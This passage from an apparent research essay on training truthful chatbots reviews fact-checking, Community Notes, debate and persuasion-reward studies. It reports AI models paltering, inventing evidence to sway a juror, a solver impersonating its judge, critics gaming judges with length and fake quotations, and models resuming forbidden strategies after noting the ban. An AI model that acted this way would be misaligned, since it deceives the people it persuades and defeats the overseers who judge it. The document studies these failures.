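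Defenders also argue that every institution makes some mistakes, so the fair test is to compare a fact-checker's whole record with the alternatives. The record looks good in Lee and colleagues' comparison of Snopes and PolitiFact, but the comparison covered only claims that both organisations chose to check, so it doesn't address the complaint about how fact-checkers select claims.

The choice of which claims to fact-check can bias a chatbot even if every verdict is right. Suppose two political parties each make 100 false claims, and fact-checkers examine 80 from one party and 20 from the other. A chatbot trained on those verdicts gets four times as much practice at correcting the first party's supporters, and the second party's supporters keep most of their mistakes. A designer could reduce this bias by paying fact-checkers to assess a random sample of the claims people make.

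### Panels of people who usually disagree

Community Notes, on the social network X, takes the decision away from professionals. Users propose short notes to add context to a post, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X does not simply count the votes. Its program tries to explain each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be. The program places raters and notes on a scale according to who tends to agree with whom; fᵤ is the rater's position on it and fₙ is the note's. The remaining term, iₙ, is how helpful people find the note beyond what their viewpoint explains. In the basic version of the system, X displays a note if iₙ reaches about 0.4.

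Suppose the average rating is 0.5, and raters form two equal camps at positions +1 and −1. If one camp rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, setting fₙ to 0.5 accounts for the whole difference. That leaves iₙ at zero, so the note stays hidden. If both camps rate the note 1, the ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so iₙ is 0.5 and the note appears.

This makes capture harder, because a faction can't publish a note by voting for it in large numbers. It would have to persuade its opponents or imitate them well enough that the program counts its votes as theirs. But both camps can share a mistake, as in Goldman's example of a flat-earth consensus. They can also fail to agree on a correct note. Most proposed notes never appear, and a training process that relied on published notes would have few labels for the most divisive claims.

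Since July 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes, though human raters still decide which ones appear. Researchers at X and several universities have proposed training the AI writers on those ratings. The raters would then both judge what counts as true and be the people the model is rewarded for persuading. The researchers acknowledge that polished but misleading notes could pass if raters' judgements of helpfulness don't closely track accuracy. Training could therefore teach an AI to manipulate the people meant to check it, even if nobody intended that.

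### Waiting for events

Checking claims against later events is the method hardest for interested parties to control, because events settle the answer instead of an appointed judge. But people still have to choose the questions and rule on unclear outcomes, and they can be pressured on both. Many disputes also never resolve. Facebook stopped removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made in May 2021, and no event since then has settled where the virus came from.

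Evans and colleagues suggest a more modest use of forecasts. Evaluators could watch prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and reconsider an old judgement when the odds move sharply. This would draw attention to outdated labels without giving bettors the final word. But someone with money could force a review by moving the price in a market with few traders.

### Safeguards and what they cost

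If a certifier publishes its labels with dates and reasons, outsiders can look for the ten captured labels among the thousand. They also need a list of the claims the certifier considered but left out. But publication also shows lobbyists which labels to attack and lets a developer train a model to do well on those claims. The certifier could keep some labels private for testing, but then outsiders couldn't check them.

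Using several certifiers makes it harder for one group to control the answers. Evans and colleagues tentatively favour this, but note that it also raises the chance that somebody captures at least one of them. How much having several certifiers helps depends on how common capture is. Suppose there are three certifiers, each with an independent chance of being captured.

| Chance of capture for each certifier | At least one of three | At least two of three | All three |
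|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 10% | 1% |
| 60% | 94% | 65% | 22% |

If capture is fairly rare, using a majority vote of three certifiers instead of relying on one halves the risk, from 20% to 10%. If most institutions are captured, as some critics believe, a majority vote is slightly worse than relying on one. Requiring all three to agree helps in both cases, but it lets any captured certifier block a true label. It is also optimistic to assume that certifiers are independent, since they copy one another, as Facebook did when it followed health organisations.

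An appeals process would let a developer, or anyone else with evidence, challenge a label. Evans and colleagues borrow this idea from the courts. If a certifier has 100,000 labels and people appeal 1% of them, at ten hours a case, the appeals would take five people about a year. That is affordable, but companies and campaign groups would probably bring most of the cases. A mother who believes a chatbot's false claim about a vaccine doesn't know she has anything to appeal, so the certifier would also need to reopen some labels on its own initiative.

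Evans and colleagues also want evaluators to mark many judgements as provisional, keep re-examining them and, where possible, reverse the penalties for mistakes. For a chatbot already trained on the wrong label, that means retraining. Revision also exposes labels to political pressure as well as new evidence, since a new government could use the same procedure to replace labels it dislikes. An expiry date is a partial answer because it forces a review even if nobody asks for one. Vought's guidance, for example, lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

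When the evidence is too weak, the certifier can abstain, as Facebook did in May 2021. The chatbot then gets no training on the questions where people may most need help. Abstention also benefits anyone who wants a question to stay open. Tobacco companies spent decades paying for research and publicity that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. If a certifier had refused to label the claim while any experts disagreed, the companies could have kept it unlabeled by keeping a few experts on their side. The certifier could prevent this by deciding which dissenters to ignore, but a captured certifier could then ignore honest ones too.

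## Whether truth is easier to argue for than falsehood

If true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones, a designer might not need truth labels or anyone to certify them. Chatbots could argue under fair rules for whatever positions people gave them, and listeners would still end up closer to the truth on average. But if false claims are just as easy to argue for, argument alone won't move people toward the truth, and the designer needs labels to know which way to move them.

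Suppose a chatbot moves listeners t points toward a claim when the claim is true and f points when it is false. The truth advantage is the gap between t and f. If a share e of the positions it argues for is false, listeners' average gain in accuracy is

(1 − e) × t − e × f

If a designer has no labels and assigns positions by tossing a coin, e is one half. The average gain is then (t − f)/2, which is zero if t and f are equal, however persuasive the chatbot is. A truth advantage would also make bad labels less harmful. The chatbot does more good than harm as long as e is below t/(t + f), which is one half if t and f are equal and two thirds if t is twice f.

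### One chatbot arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues measured both numbers in three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation. The researchers treat conspiracy theories as a reasonable stand-in for false claims, although some are true.

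In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points on average when it argued against a theory and raised belief by 13.7 points when it argued for one. The difference in size between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the chatbot described purported classified documents and laboratory findings.

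Truth had one advantage that doesn't show in the averages. Arguing against a conspiracy theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved only 8% that far. But participants rated the pro-conspiracy chatbot's arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. A company that trained a chatbot on such ratings would be rewarding it for promoting conspiracy theories.

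The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and produced similar results. The model raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", whichever side it argued. It still lowered belief by 11.2 points when arguing against a claim, but now raised it by only 4.8 when arguing for one. With effects of that size, a chatbot would help its listeners on average even if six in ten of its labels were wrong.

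About half of that advantage came from the roughly 15% of pro-conspiracy conversations in which the model didn't really argue for the theory. Often it began in favour, brought up accurate facts, and ended up arguing against. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model did argue for the theory, or would have done so if asked, the gap between the two sides shrank from 6.4 points to 3.2. The paper also reports that the pro-conspiracy effect in these conversations was 67% smaller than the ordinary model's, which would mean a larger gap. That is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since leaving out conversations that lowered belief should raise the average of the rest. A model trained to win arguments would probably learn not to switch sides, so 3.2 points is the better estimate of how much a designer could expect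 the truth to help.

People who had talked to a pro-conspiracy chatbot then had a second conversation, in which the model rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to slightly below where it had started, so the damage was reversible, at least immediately afterwards. But the researchers had already told these people that the first chatbot had misled them, so the result doesn't show that the rebuttal would have worked if nobody had told them which side was right.

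### Misleading people with accurate claims

In the third experiment, the claims on both sides were about equally accurate. A fact-checking model gave them average scores of 91 out of 100 when GPT-4o argued against a theory and 90 when it argued for one. In the first experiment, the scores were 79 and 70. So the 4.8 points the pro-conspiracy chatbot still gained can't have come mainly from false statements. Costello and colleagues attribute them to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

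Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, works because listeners assume that a speaker has told them what matters. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether there was a conspiracy to kill President Kennedy, and it replies that a congressional committee investigated the murder and concluded in 1979 that there probably was. The chatbot leaves out that the committee relied heavily on a sound recording, and that a panel of the National Academy of Sciences rejected the committee's reading of the recording in 1982. Every sentence in the reply is true, but the listener would come away more confident in the conspiracy than the evidence justifies. A chatbot can also palter by putting two true claims side by side so that one seems to explain the other.

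Even without the instruction to be accurate, the pro-conspiracy chatbot didn't depend on lies. In the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims, it raised belief by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. It is therefore unclear why the instruction had such a large effect. Banning false claims may have mattered less than another change the instruction caused, such as in how often the model mentioned the other side's evidence. These results are only suggestive, because people weren't randomly assigned to accurate conversations, and some theories have more true facts in their favour than others.

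A rule against false statements still allows paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. If developers trained a chatbot with an assigned-position reward under that rule, the highest-scoring conversations for a false position would be those that paltered most effectively. A truth-directed reward would penalize those conversations, but only if the designer had put the false conclusion on the list of claims and labelled it correctly. Designers would therefore still need labels even if the rules of argument were fair.

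### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

In quiz experiments by Liu and colleagues, people followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to right answers nearly twice as often as to wrong ones, but most of this apparent advantage for truth existed before anyone argued. Other participants took the quiz alone and got 70.2% of the answers right, so a partner who said nothing would have appeared to persuade people of about 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

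A fairer test is how much each persuader changed people's scores from what they would have been alone. The paper measures accuracy separately from agreement with the persuader, so the figures don't match exactly. The DeepSeek results come from a follow-up experiment with a partly different set of questions.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | When it argued for right answers | When it argued for wrong answers |
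|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

By this measure, both models lowered scores more when they argued for wrong answers than they raised them when they argued for right ones. Someone whose partner argued for right and wrong answers equally often would have scored about 1.5 points lower with Claude than alone, and 4.6 points lower with DeepSeek.

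Part of the reason is that people had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Working alone, they got only about 30% of the questions wrong. Claude corrected the equivalent of about 41% of those wrong answers when it argued for the truth (12.2 points), and spoiled the equivalent of about 22% of the right ones when it argued for falsehood (15.1 points). By that measure, it was nearly twice as effective when it argued for the truth. If those rates held on other subjects, letting Claude argue both ways would help people wherever fewer than about two thirds of them already knew the answer, and hurt them elsewhere.

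The truth advantage also grew during the quiz. With each question, people became about 1.6 points less likely to follow Claude to a wrong answer, while their willingness to follow it to a right one didn't clearly change. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. However, people had money at stake on every answer, which gave them a reason to stay alert that most chatbot users don't have.

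### What the listener already knows

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on when true claims have an advantage. In its four experiments, people answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor that argued for an assigned answer. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. Over the first four discussions, some advisors always argued for the right answer, some always argued for the wrong one, and some argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in some experiments but not in others.

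Some participants in the third experiment got no such feedback. When they initially disagreed with the advisor, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was right and 48% if it was wrong. Other participants got only a one-line hint that stated an answer without reasons. Right hints persuaded people 25% of the time and wrong ones 32%, so right answers weren't simply more plausible to begin with, and their advantage seems to have come from the conversation.

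The gap between 81% and 48% may partly reflect trust that people gained or lost along the way, because each advisor in this comparison was either always right or always wrong. On the first question, before the advisor had any record, the figures were 65% and 59%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also hadn't planned the comparison in advance, which is another reason not to rely on it.

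From all four experiments, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the advisor's record couldn't have affected the comparison between right and wrong answers. The models persuaded people 81% of the time when they argued for right answers and 71% of the time when they argued for wrong ones. The size of the gap depended on how confident people were before the conversation.

| Listener's starting confidence | Wrong listeners persuaded of the right answer | Right listeners persuaded of the wrong answer |
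|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

These estimates, from a statistical model fitted to all the conversations, suggest that arguments for the truth were hardly more persuasive in themselves than arguments for falsehood. The gap comes almost entirely from people who were already sure of the right answer and probably knew enough to see what was wrong with the advisor's case.

That kind of truth advantage is weakest when people don't know much about a topic, which is when they need it most and when they usually ask a chatbot. A mother who has good reasons to be sure a vaccine is safe can resist a bad argument against it, but she isn't the one asking. Confidence is also not a reliable sign of knowledge. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

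### Persuaders who can't keep up a lie

Part of the truth advantage comes from the persuader. In the fourth experiment, human advisors won people over 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Human advisors did worst when they had to argue for a wrong answer after choosing the right one themselves, succeeding 26% of the time.

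Models sometimes failed in a similar way, by conceding. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day five, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Across all the experiments, models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer, and in one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a right one. When Jones and colleagues excluded the conversations with concessions, the pooled truth advantage fell slightly below the usual threshold for significance.

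GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then, but GPT-4.5 had conceded even on the remaining questions. If some of the truth advantage depends on persuaders abandoning a bad case, it will shrink as models get better at following instructions. The quiz results fit this pattern. People followed human persuaders to right answers more often than to wrong ones by 50 points, but the gap was 43 points for Claude, which was more persuasive.

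Another problem is that the right answer was usually the one the model would have given without an assigned side. Jones and colleagues point out that models may argue better for what they are already inclined to say. If so, a model that had learned a false claim from bad training labels might argue for it more convincingly than for the truth. The results for human advisors are somewhat reassuring, because the advisors argued for right answers about as well when they had first got the question wrong (57%) as when they had got it right (55%).

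### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the participants. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure. The most confident people in their sample rated a conspiracy theory at 75 out of 100, which means leaning toward it with about 50% confidence on the scale that Jones and colleagues used. At that level, the advisor experiments predict almost no truth advantage, and GPT-4o showed none unless the researchers told it to be accurate. The quiz takers knew most of the answers, so they were better able to resist false arguments.

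The rules also differed, and persuaders were free to lie in the experiments with little or no truth advantage. Models arguing for wrong answers made false statements in 94% of conversations with the advisors. Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. Paltering, or misleading without saying anything false, therefore seems to be something models do when a rule keeps them from lying. It would also be hard to ban, because two researchers who independently coded a sample of the conversations agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything else they coded.

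An accuracy rule weakened false arguments in the one study that tested it, but nobody has tested whether it would still do so after training on a persuasion reward. Training on listener accuracy, as in the house-selling experiment, does not depend on the answer because it uses labels to determine which way the model should move listeners' beliefs.

### Debate in place of labels

A listener who hears from only one chatbot has no easy way to find out what it left out. Debate adds an opponent that benefits from pointing out those omissions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which one is right. The judge's decision determines which system gets the reward, so training needs no truth label.

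Suppose one debater tells a mother about the doctor who died shortly after a vaccination. Its opponent replies that millions of people had the vaccine, that some of them would have died in those weeks anyway, and that large trials found no extra deaths. The mother doesn't need to know any of this beforehand, as long as she can see that the second point answers the first and that the first debater has no good reply. Debate could deal with paltering better than a sentence-by-sentence fact-check can, because the opponent supplies the missing context. The proposal depends on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

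If a model can choose which side to argue, training pushes it toward the truth as long as the judge picks the true side more than half the time. With a judge who does so in 60% of debates, the model wins 60% of the time by arguing for the truth and 40% by arguing against it. On a subject where the judge picks the true side only 40% of the time, the same training pushes the model toward falsehood. A judge who is biased about vaccines therefore does the same damage as a batch of wrong labels about vaccines. Because the judge's decisions replace labels, whoever chooses the judge has much of the power that a certifier would have.

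*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) provided the best-known early support for the idea that truth is easier to argue for. Its debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. With a single advocate, the advantage of arguing for the truth shrank as the advocate became more persuasive. If that contrast holds generally, it is the best reason to prefer debate to a single advocate, because an opponent would make persuasive skill favour the truth, when it would otherwise help falsehood just as much.

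Hiding a text from the judge gives the debaters something to teach. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier tests without hidden texts, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

### Human judges and model judges

Carro and colleagues ran their own test without a hidden text, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. For example, on the subject of supersonic passenger aircraft, a judge might have to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. This is hard for someone who thinks such aircraft never carried passengers. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

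Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A separate group of judges questioned a single advocate, which argued for the true statement in some conversations and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change, though they became more confident. One would expect average accuracy to stay flat if the advocate was about as persuasive on either side, as GPT-4o was with conspiracy theories.

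The result is encouraging but smaller than it looks. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the other had about 80. The debate group started below 50%, so it had more room to improve, and it ended only a little above 50%. With groups this small, the final gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could also be chance. The researchers got better results when they pooled the votes of several people who had read the debates and gave more weight to confident votes, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

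Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this might be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the better models already knew most of the facts and had little to gain, while the small ones couldn't assess the arguments. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, a judge that was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge that was alone in holding the wrong one. In panels made up of different models, lone judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

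The promising results come from human judges, but training a model by debate takes far more verdicts than people could supply, so a developer would mostly have to use model judges.

### Training a model by debate

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which tested debate as a source of reward. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward.) The researchers trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems in two roles. As the solver it wrote a solution, and as the critic it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure progress.

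For comparison, they trained a solver without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver kept most of its gains.

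| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with an unaided judge and training with correct labels, which gave the best result. The two-point gain is small, but debate's steadiness may matter more. Without labels, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy then declines slowly is safer than one whose accuracy collapses.

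One part of the study supports the idea that truth is easier to argue for, at least in mathematics. The researchers told some solvers to give wrong answers on purpose. During training, these solvers learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems properly, and their peak accuracy was about the same as that of the other solvers. Kenton and colleagues think a correct solution was the easier way to win. This happened with and without a critic, so it was partly due to the subject, since mathematical working can be checked more strictly than most arguments about vaccines or history.

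The critic also learned to win unfairly. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every time, because the judge favored longer ones. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words or fewer, which also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think training by debate will probably teach models to fool the judge unless designers restrict the players. With an even weaker judge, the critic began inventing quotations, much as the prosecutor model had invented evidence.

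In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic more when the judge reached the correct verdict, so the critic had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones. When the researchers trained the same model to mark solutions itself, it learned to do so accurately, so it was capable of telling which were right. But even when rewarded using correct labels, the critic was slow to learn how to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

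## Which means of persuasion the reward encourages

A truth-directed reward depends on where a listener's beliefs end up, so training favours whatever changes minds most reliably, which could be a clear account of a real clinical trial or a vivid account of an invented one. Researchers have studied which means work by testing chatbots on large numbers of people, and by training models to persuade and then counting the tricks they use. In most of these studies the models argued for assigned positions, so applying the results to a truth-directed reward requires some inference.

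### What changes people's minds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk with 76,977 British adults and argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Each model had instructions to use one of eight approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, offering plenty of facts and evidence, or simply being as persuasive as possible.

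Facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across the eight approaches, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points.

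The researchers also used belief change to choose a chatbot's replies. They trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the person saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. With two open-source Llama models, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. Each conversation contained about one more checkable claim, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

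Other changes that made models more persuasive lowered accuracy further. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, compared with 16% on average.

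The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. A Llama model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too little to show how persuasive a model that lied freely could be. Better evidence comes from comparing all the conditions, where conversations with the same number of claims were no more persuasive when more of those claims were inaccurate. This suggests that people responded to how much evidence they heard and mostly couldn't tell which of it was false. If so, rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs wouldn't train it to check its facts.

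Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, calls the findings good news for human rationality, because evidence persuaded people more than a collection of psychological techniques did. Stafford also expects people to stop trusting models that sacrifice accuracy. This loss of trust could restrain a company over several years, but it would come too late to affect a reward calculated at the end of one conversation.

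Evidence also seems to be what changes the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of a debunking conversation with GPT-4 on 1,297 people. The conversations still worked when people knew the AI was trying to change their minds, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade them. They stopped working only when GPT-4 had to persuade people without counterevidence. A later experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked even when people thought the AI was human. The AI was usually arguing for the truth, so these experiments come closer than the political ones to what a truth-directed reward would measure. They suggest that such a reward, if it came from real people, would favour evidence. But nobody had trained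 GPT-4 to persuade without evidence, and a model with thousands of practice conversations might learn to do so.

Openly manipulative tactics don't always make a model more persuasive. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In some conversations, the model was instructed to manipulate people, for example through guilt, fear or false urgency. In others, it had the same goal but no such instructions. In discussions of public policy, the instructions raised the share of replies containing manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3% but didn't make the model better at changing beliefs. In discussions of food supplements, the model reversed more people's preferences when it had the instructions.

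Among individual tactics, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and disparaging other groups of people with more. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. If they reflect cause and effect, a reward for belief change would teach a chatbot to frighten hesitant parents less often and to more often disparage people those parents disagree with.

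### What a prosecutor learned from a stubborn juror

In the Old Bailey experiment, the prosecutor learned directly from its reward. Wei and colleagues trained two small Qwen models as prosecutors on 1,121 historical trials and tested them on another 100. The prosecutor had a list of the real evidence in each trial and could give a speech of up to about 500 words. The juror, a larger Qwen model, began some runs with a credence of 0.5 in the defendant's guilt. In others, a "stubborn" juror began at 0.1 and was instructed to demand overwhelming evidence.

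After 100 steps of training, both prosecutors moved the stubborn juror by 0.86 on average, up from 0.49 for the smaller one and 0.37 for the larger one. A juror who starts at 0.1 can move by at most 0.9, so both prosecutors brought the juror close to certainty in most cases, including weak ones.

The models persuaded jurors partly by inventing evidence, more than six times per trial against the stubborn juror. By the end of that training, nearly every trial included at least one invention. When the smaller model trained against the neutral juror instead, 73% of trials did. The prosecutor was instructed to be honest about what it presented, but in one theft case it cited surveillance video from a pub, even though the latest trial in the collection took place in 1913. The models also made up much more than before when they sold houses or gave nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't trained on.

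The researchers had a model check 8,800 conversations for 42 persuasion strategies. They classed 31 as aligned, meaning acceptable, and 11 as misaligned. After adjusting for the strength of each case, the model and its instructions, they found that misrepresenting real evidence, presenting false information and "belief coercion" were among the strategies associated with the largest belief shifts. Belief coercion means dictating the juror's conclusion, for example by announcing that the evidence pushes the probability of guilt above 90%. Logical argument and anchoring, both classed as aligned, were also associated with large shifts. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest success, so the model could learn whichever it found first.

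Two features of the game made inventing evidence unusually rewarding. The juror's instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true", so the juror had little reason to doubt it. The list of real evidence was also fixed, so once the prosecutor had used all of it, it could add more only by inventing it. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots, by contrast, could draw on everything they had learned about British politics. Both results fit the idea that listeners respond to the amount of apparent evidence, and that models start inventing evidence when the real evidence runs short.

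Part of the result may also be due to the juror being a language model. Stating a probability is an obvious way to influence a model that has to write one down, and it may work less well on people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared eight models with users of ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and mark replies that changed their minds. The models played the person who had posted the opinion and judged whether each reply would change it. Their agreement with the real people was between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

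The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility, such as professional expertise, and too little to emotional appeals. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more often persuaded by new material. A chatbot trained to persuade these models would therefore probably learn to claim expertise more often than people's reactions would justify, and it would earn more reward for inventing an expert, such as a paediatrician. Training against several models might not help much, because Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

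### Penalizing the tricks

Wei and colleagues also tried to eliminate these tricks through training. They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy, from a list of 11, that a checking model found in a conversation. Inventing evidence then increased the reward only if it raised the juror's credence by more than 0.3. A speech that used three of the strategies lost 0.9, the maximum reward available from a stubborn juror.

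The researchers also gave the prosecutor a list of allowed and forbidden strategies. Before the penalized training, some models learned from conversations by GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, in which the checking model had found no misaligned strategies.

| Prosecutor | Misaligned strategies | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, penalty only | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Larger model, penalty only | −55.3% | +26.0% |
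| Smaller model, clean examples and penalty | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Larger model, clean examples and penalty | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalty made the models much less persuasive than they could have been. Training without it, and with plainer instructions, had raised the belief shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, in half as many steps. Some of that extra persuasion came from invented evidence, so it was worth losing.

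Without the penalty, neither instructions nor clean examples were enough to keep models from using forbidden strategies. Models that behaved better at first soon returned to these strategies, sometimes after noting in their reasoning that they weren't allowed. Training the prosecutor to recognise fabricated claims didn't help much either. It learned to spot them almost perfectly but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

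The penalty worked better against coercion than against falsehood. This may be partly because it applied only once per strategy in each conversation, so a prosecutor that had already invented one witness could invent five more without further penalty. Penalizing each invention would discourage the additional ones.

The same model played the juror, imposed the penalties and measured the improvement, so the prosecutor may have learned to hide some tricks from it. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 conversations, including some by penalized models. This makes it less likely that the prosecutor hid tricks on a large scale, although the reviewers saw those verdicts before giving their own.

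The penalty also covers only the strategies the researchers chose to call misaligned. Their list of acceptable strategies includes anchoring, which they define as using "the first piece of information as a reference point" to influence someone. This could describe something harmless, such as starting with how common a disease is, but it also covers mentioning an extreme number so that later estimates stay close to it. The second use is a bias-exploiting means of persuasion, because it works through a predictable error in thinking instead of through the evidence. A prosecutor that stopped inventing witnesses and used anchoring instead would count as better aligned. The acceptable list also includes priming, which the researchers describe as often unconscious, as well as compliments, time pressure and telling people what they already believe.

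### The same reward with the right answer

Nobody has trained the Old Bailey prosecutor on correct verdicts, so we can only infer how it would behave under a truth-directed reward. If the defendant is guilty, the reward is the same as in the original experiment, so the model still earns an extra 0.36 by inventing a witness who raises the juror's credence in guilt from 0.6 to 0.96. If the defendant is innocent, the model can earn the same amount by inventing an alibi.

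One thing would change. A model that doesn't see the label has to work out which side is probably right before choosing what to argue. That gives it a reason to assess the evidence carefully, but no reason to describe the evidence honestly to the juror. Suppose that when the model decides to argue for guilt, it is right 80% of the time. An honest speech moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.6, and a speech with invented evidence moves the juror to 0.96. Under linear distance, the expected rewards are

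Honest speech: (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.50 = 0.30

Invented evidence: (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.86 = 0.52

Using squared error reduces the advantage of inventing evidence but doesn't remove it. The honest speech gets about 0.45 and the dishonest one 0.46, because leaving the juror too doubtful loses slightly more reward than leaving the juror too sure. A model that invents just enough evidence to bring the juror to 0.8 gets the most, 0.49. A proper scoring rule discourages the model from making the juror overconfident, but exaggerating the evidence can still be the quickest way to get the juror to the right level of confidence.

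In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained maths tutors on a reward much like this one, based on how often a simulated student could solve a problem after talking with the tutor. When that was the only term in the reward, the student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for the untrained tutor. But the trained tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3%. One tutor trained with a heavy penalty for poor teaching gave away only 5.4% of solutions, and the student's success rate rose by 21.2 points.

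Telling a student the right answer is honest and often exactly what someone wants from a chatbot, but the result matters here because the tutor learned the easiest method that worked. A chatbot talking to a mother who doubts that the vaccine is safe has to support its claims, and inventing evidence is as easy as giving real evidence unless the reward penalizes fabrication.

### Counting beliefs about the evidence

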